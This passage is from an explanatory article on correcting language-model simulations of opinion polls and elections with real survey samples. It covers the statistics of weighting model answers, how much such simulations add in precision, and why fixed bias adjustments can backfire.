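The method works because a random sample resembles the population. On average, the first term equals the true figure plus the model's error, and the bracket equals the same error with the opposite sign. The two errors cancel, so the researcher doesn't need to know whether the model's error came from an elite skew, a liberal lean or too much caution. But if graduates are more likely to answer the survey, and the researcher doesn't adjust for this, the corrected estimate will lean toward graduates.

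Krsteski and colleagues tested rectification with 100 people's answers to each of three questions, about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. Without rectification, four ways of simulating the surveys missed the true averages by 35% to 86%, averaged over the questions. The best-weighted version of rectification cut the error to about 3% to 5%.

Most of the credit for this belongs to the 100 people. To see why, let λ be the weight given to the model and rearrange the formula:

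corrected estimate = people's average + λ × (model's average for the large group − model's average for the small sample)

With λ = 0, the estimate is 48%, the result of an ordinary poll. With λ = 1, it is 50%, as before. The model provides only some evidence that the people in the sample happen to be two points less supportive than the public. How much weight that evidence deserves depends on how well the model predicts which individuals support the policy.

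Let ρ be the correlation between the model's answers and people's answers, and let σ_y and σ_m be the standard deviations of the people's and the model's answers. If the large group is big enough for its own sampling error to be negligible, then with n people in the sample,

variance of the estimate = (σ_y² − 2λρσ_yσ_m + λ²σ_m²) / n

The variance is smallest when λ = ρσ_y / σ_m, where it equals σ_y²(1 − ρ²) / n. An ordinary poll has a variance of σ_y² / n, so n interviews combined with the model are as precise as n / (1 − ρ²) interviews without it.

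| Correlation between model and person | What 200 interviews are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 |
| 0.5 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 |

The Columbia digital twins achieved a correlation of about 0.2 with more than 500 answers per person. At that level, the model saves a pollster eight interviews. It would need a correlation above 0.7 to save 200.

Giving the model too much weight is worse than ignoring it. If its answers vary as much as people's do, a correlation of 0.2 at full weight (λ = 1) makes 200 interviews only as informative as 125. Krsteski and colleagues found that full weight reduced the value of the interviews by about a third or more on average, while the best weight increased it by between 1% and 14%, depending on the question and the method. The best weights averaged between 0.05 and 0.3 across the three questions. Their models were small even for 2025, and better models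 might justify more weight.

When the model is already accurate, rectification can make it slightly worse. Choi and colleagues' best prompt gave average ratings of 2.02 and 3.13, when the real averages were 2.04 and 3.13. Correcting those averages with the 74 people's ratings moved them to 2.11 and 3.07. The same correction greatly improved the worst prompt's averages, bringing them to 2.12 and 3.08. The corrected averages were similar for both prompts because they mostly reflected the same 74 people, including that sample's random error.

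Researchers also can't use the same people's answers for both fine-tuning and rectification, because a model that has memorised the answers makes no errors on them to measure. In Choi and colleagues' test, correcting the text-writing model in this way moved its average for false claims only from 1.57 to 1.58. With 1,000 people's answers about diet, Krsteski and colleagues got the smallest error by using 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for rectification.

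Applying the same correction to everyone can leave an elite skew in the estimates for each group. Suppose a model's estimate is right for graduates and 20 points too high for everyone else, who make up 60% of the public. Subtracting the average error of 12 points from every group gives the correct total, but leaves the estimate for people without degrees eight points too high and makes the one for graduates 12 points too low. Krsteski and colleagues found that a general correction reduced the error for six of seven groups in the diet survey, but increased it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. Correcting each group separately would avoid this, but would require interviewing enough people in each one.

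Rectification can correct only an estimate of what voters currently intend to do. Forecasters can't apply it directly to a future event, such as next year's election, because nobody can sample the result yet.

### The risk of overcorrecting

A fixed adjustment needs no new interviews, but it can make a forecast worse. If models underestimated populist parties at the last election, a forecaster might add four points to those parties' share at the next one. This helps only if the model again underestimates them by more than two points. If its forecast is one point too low, the adjustment makes it three points too high.

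Estimating the bonus from several elections helps less than one might hope. Suppose a model's error has a true average of μ and varies around it with a standard deviation of σ. Subtracting the average error from k past elections reduces the expected squared error only if

μ² > σ² / k

If errors vary by four points, a correction based on four elections is worth making only when the true lean is more than two points. With one past election, the lean would have to be more than four.

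Models' errors have changed direction between versions. When von der Heyde and colleagues simulated German voters in the 2017 election, GPT-3.5 underestimated the AfD and predicted too many non-voters. Using the same survey, Holtdirk and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to overestimate both the AfD and the Left party, and hardly ever predicted that someone would not vote. The overestimates were clearest when the prompts left out party attachment, which the GPT-3.5 prompts had included, so the prompts may explain part of the reversal. Whatever the cause, a forecaster who added points for populists based on the first study would have made GPT-4o's predictions worse.

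A fixed bonus for Republicans could have backfired in the same way in the United States. GPT-4o's simplest simulation of the 2024 election was 21 points too favourable to Democrats, but Verasight's simulation of the 2026 Senate races was already too favourable to Republicans. Boelaert and colleagues found that errors change at random from topic to topic, which is an even stronger argument against a fixed adjustment for opinion polls.

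An adjustment based on what elites think about each question would at least allow the direction to change. A researcher who had measured the skew could run the earlier equation backwards, with p for public support, q for elite support and m for the model's estimate:

p = (m − a − bq) / (1 − b)

With a = 0, b = 0.5 and elite support of 60%, the formula turns the earlier example's estimate of 50% back into the true 40%. But if the model had no skew on this question and correctly estimated 40%, the formula would give (40 − 30) / 0.5 = 20%, which is 20 points too low. Dividing by 0.5 also doubles any random error in the model's estimate. Nobody appears to have tested this correction, and it would be safe only if b stayed about the same across questions that weren't used to estimate it.

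Cerina and Duch suggest treating models the way poll analysts treat polling companies, by estimating each one's usual error on a given task and subtracting it. They acknowledge that every new characteristic, prompt or model might need a fresh estimate. Developers now replace their models several times between elections, so a forecaster may never observe enough errors from one model to estimate its lean.
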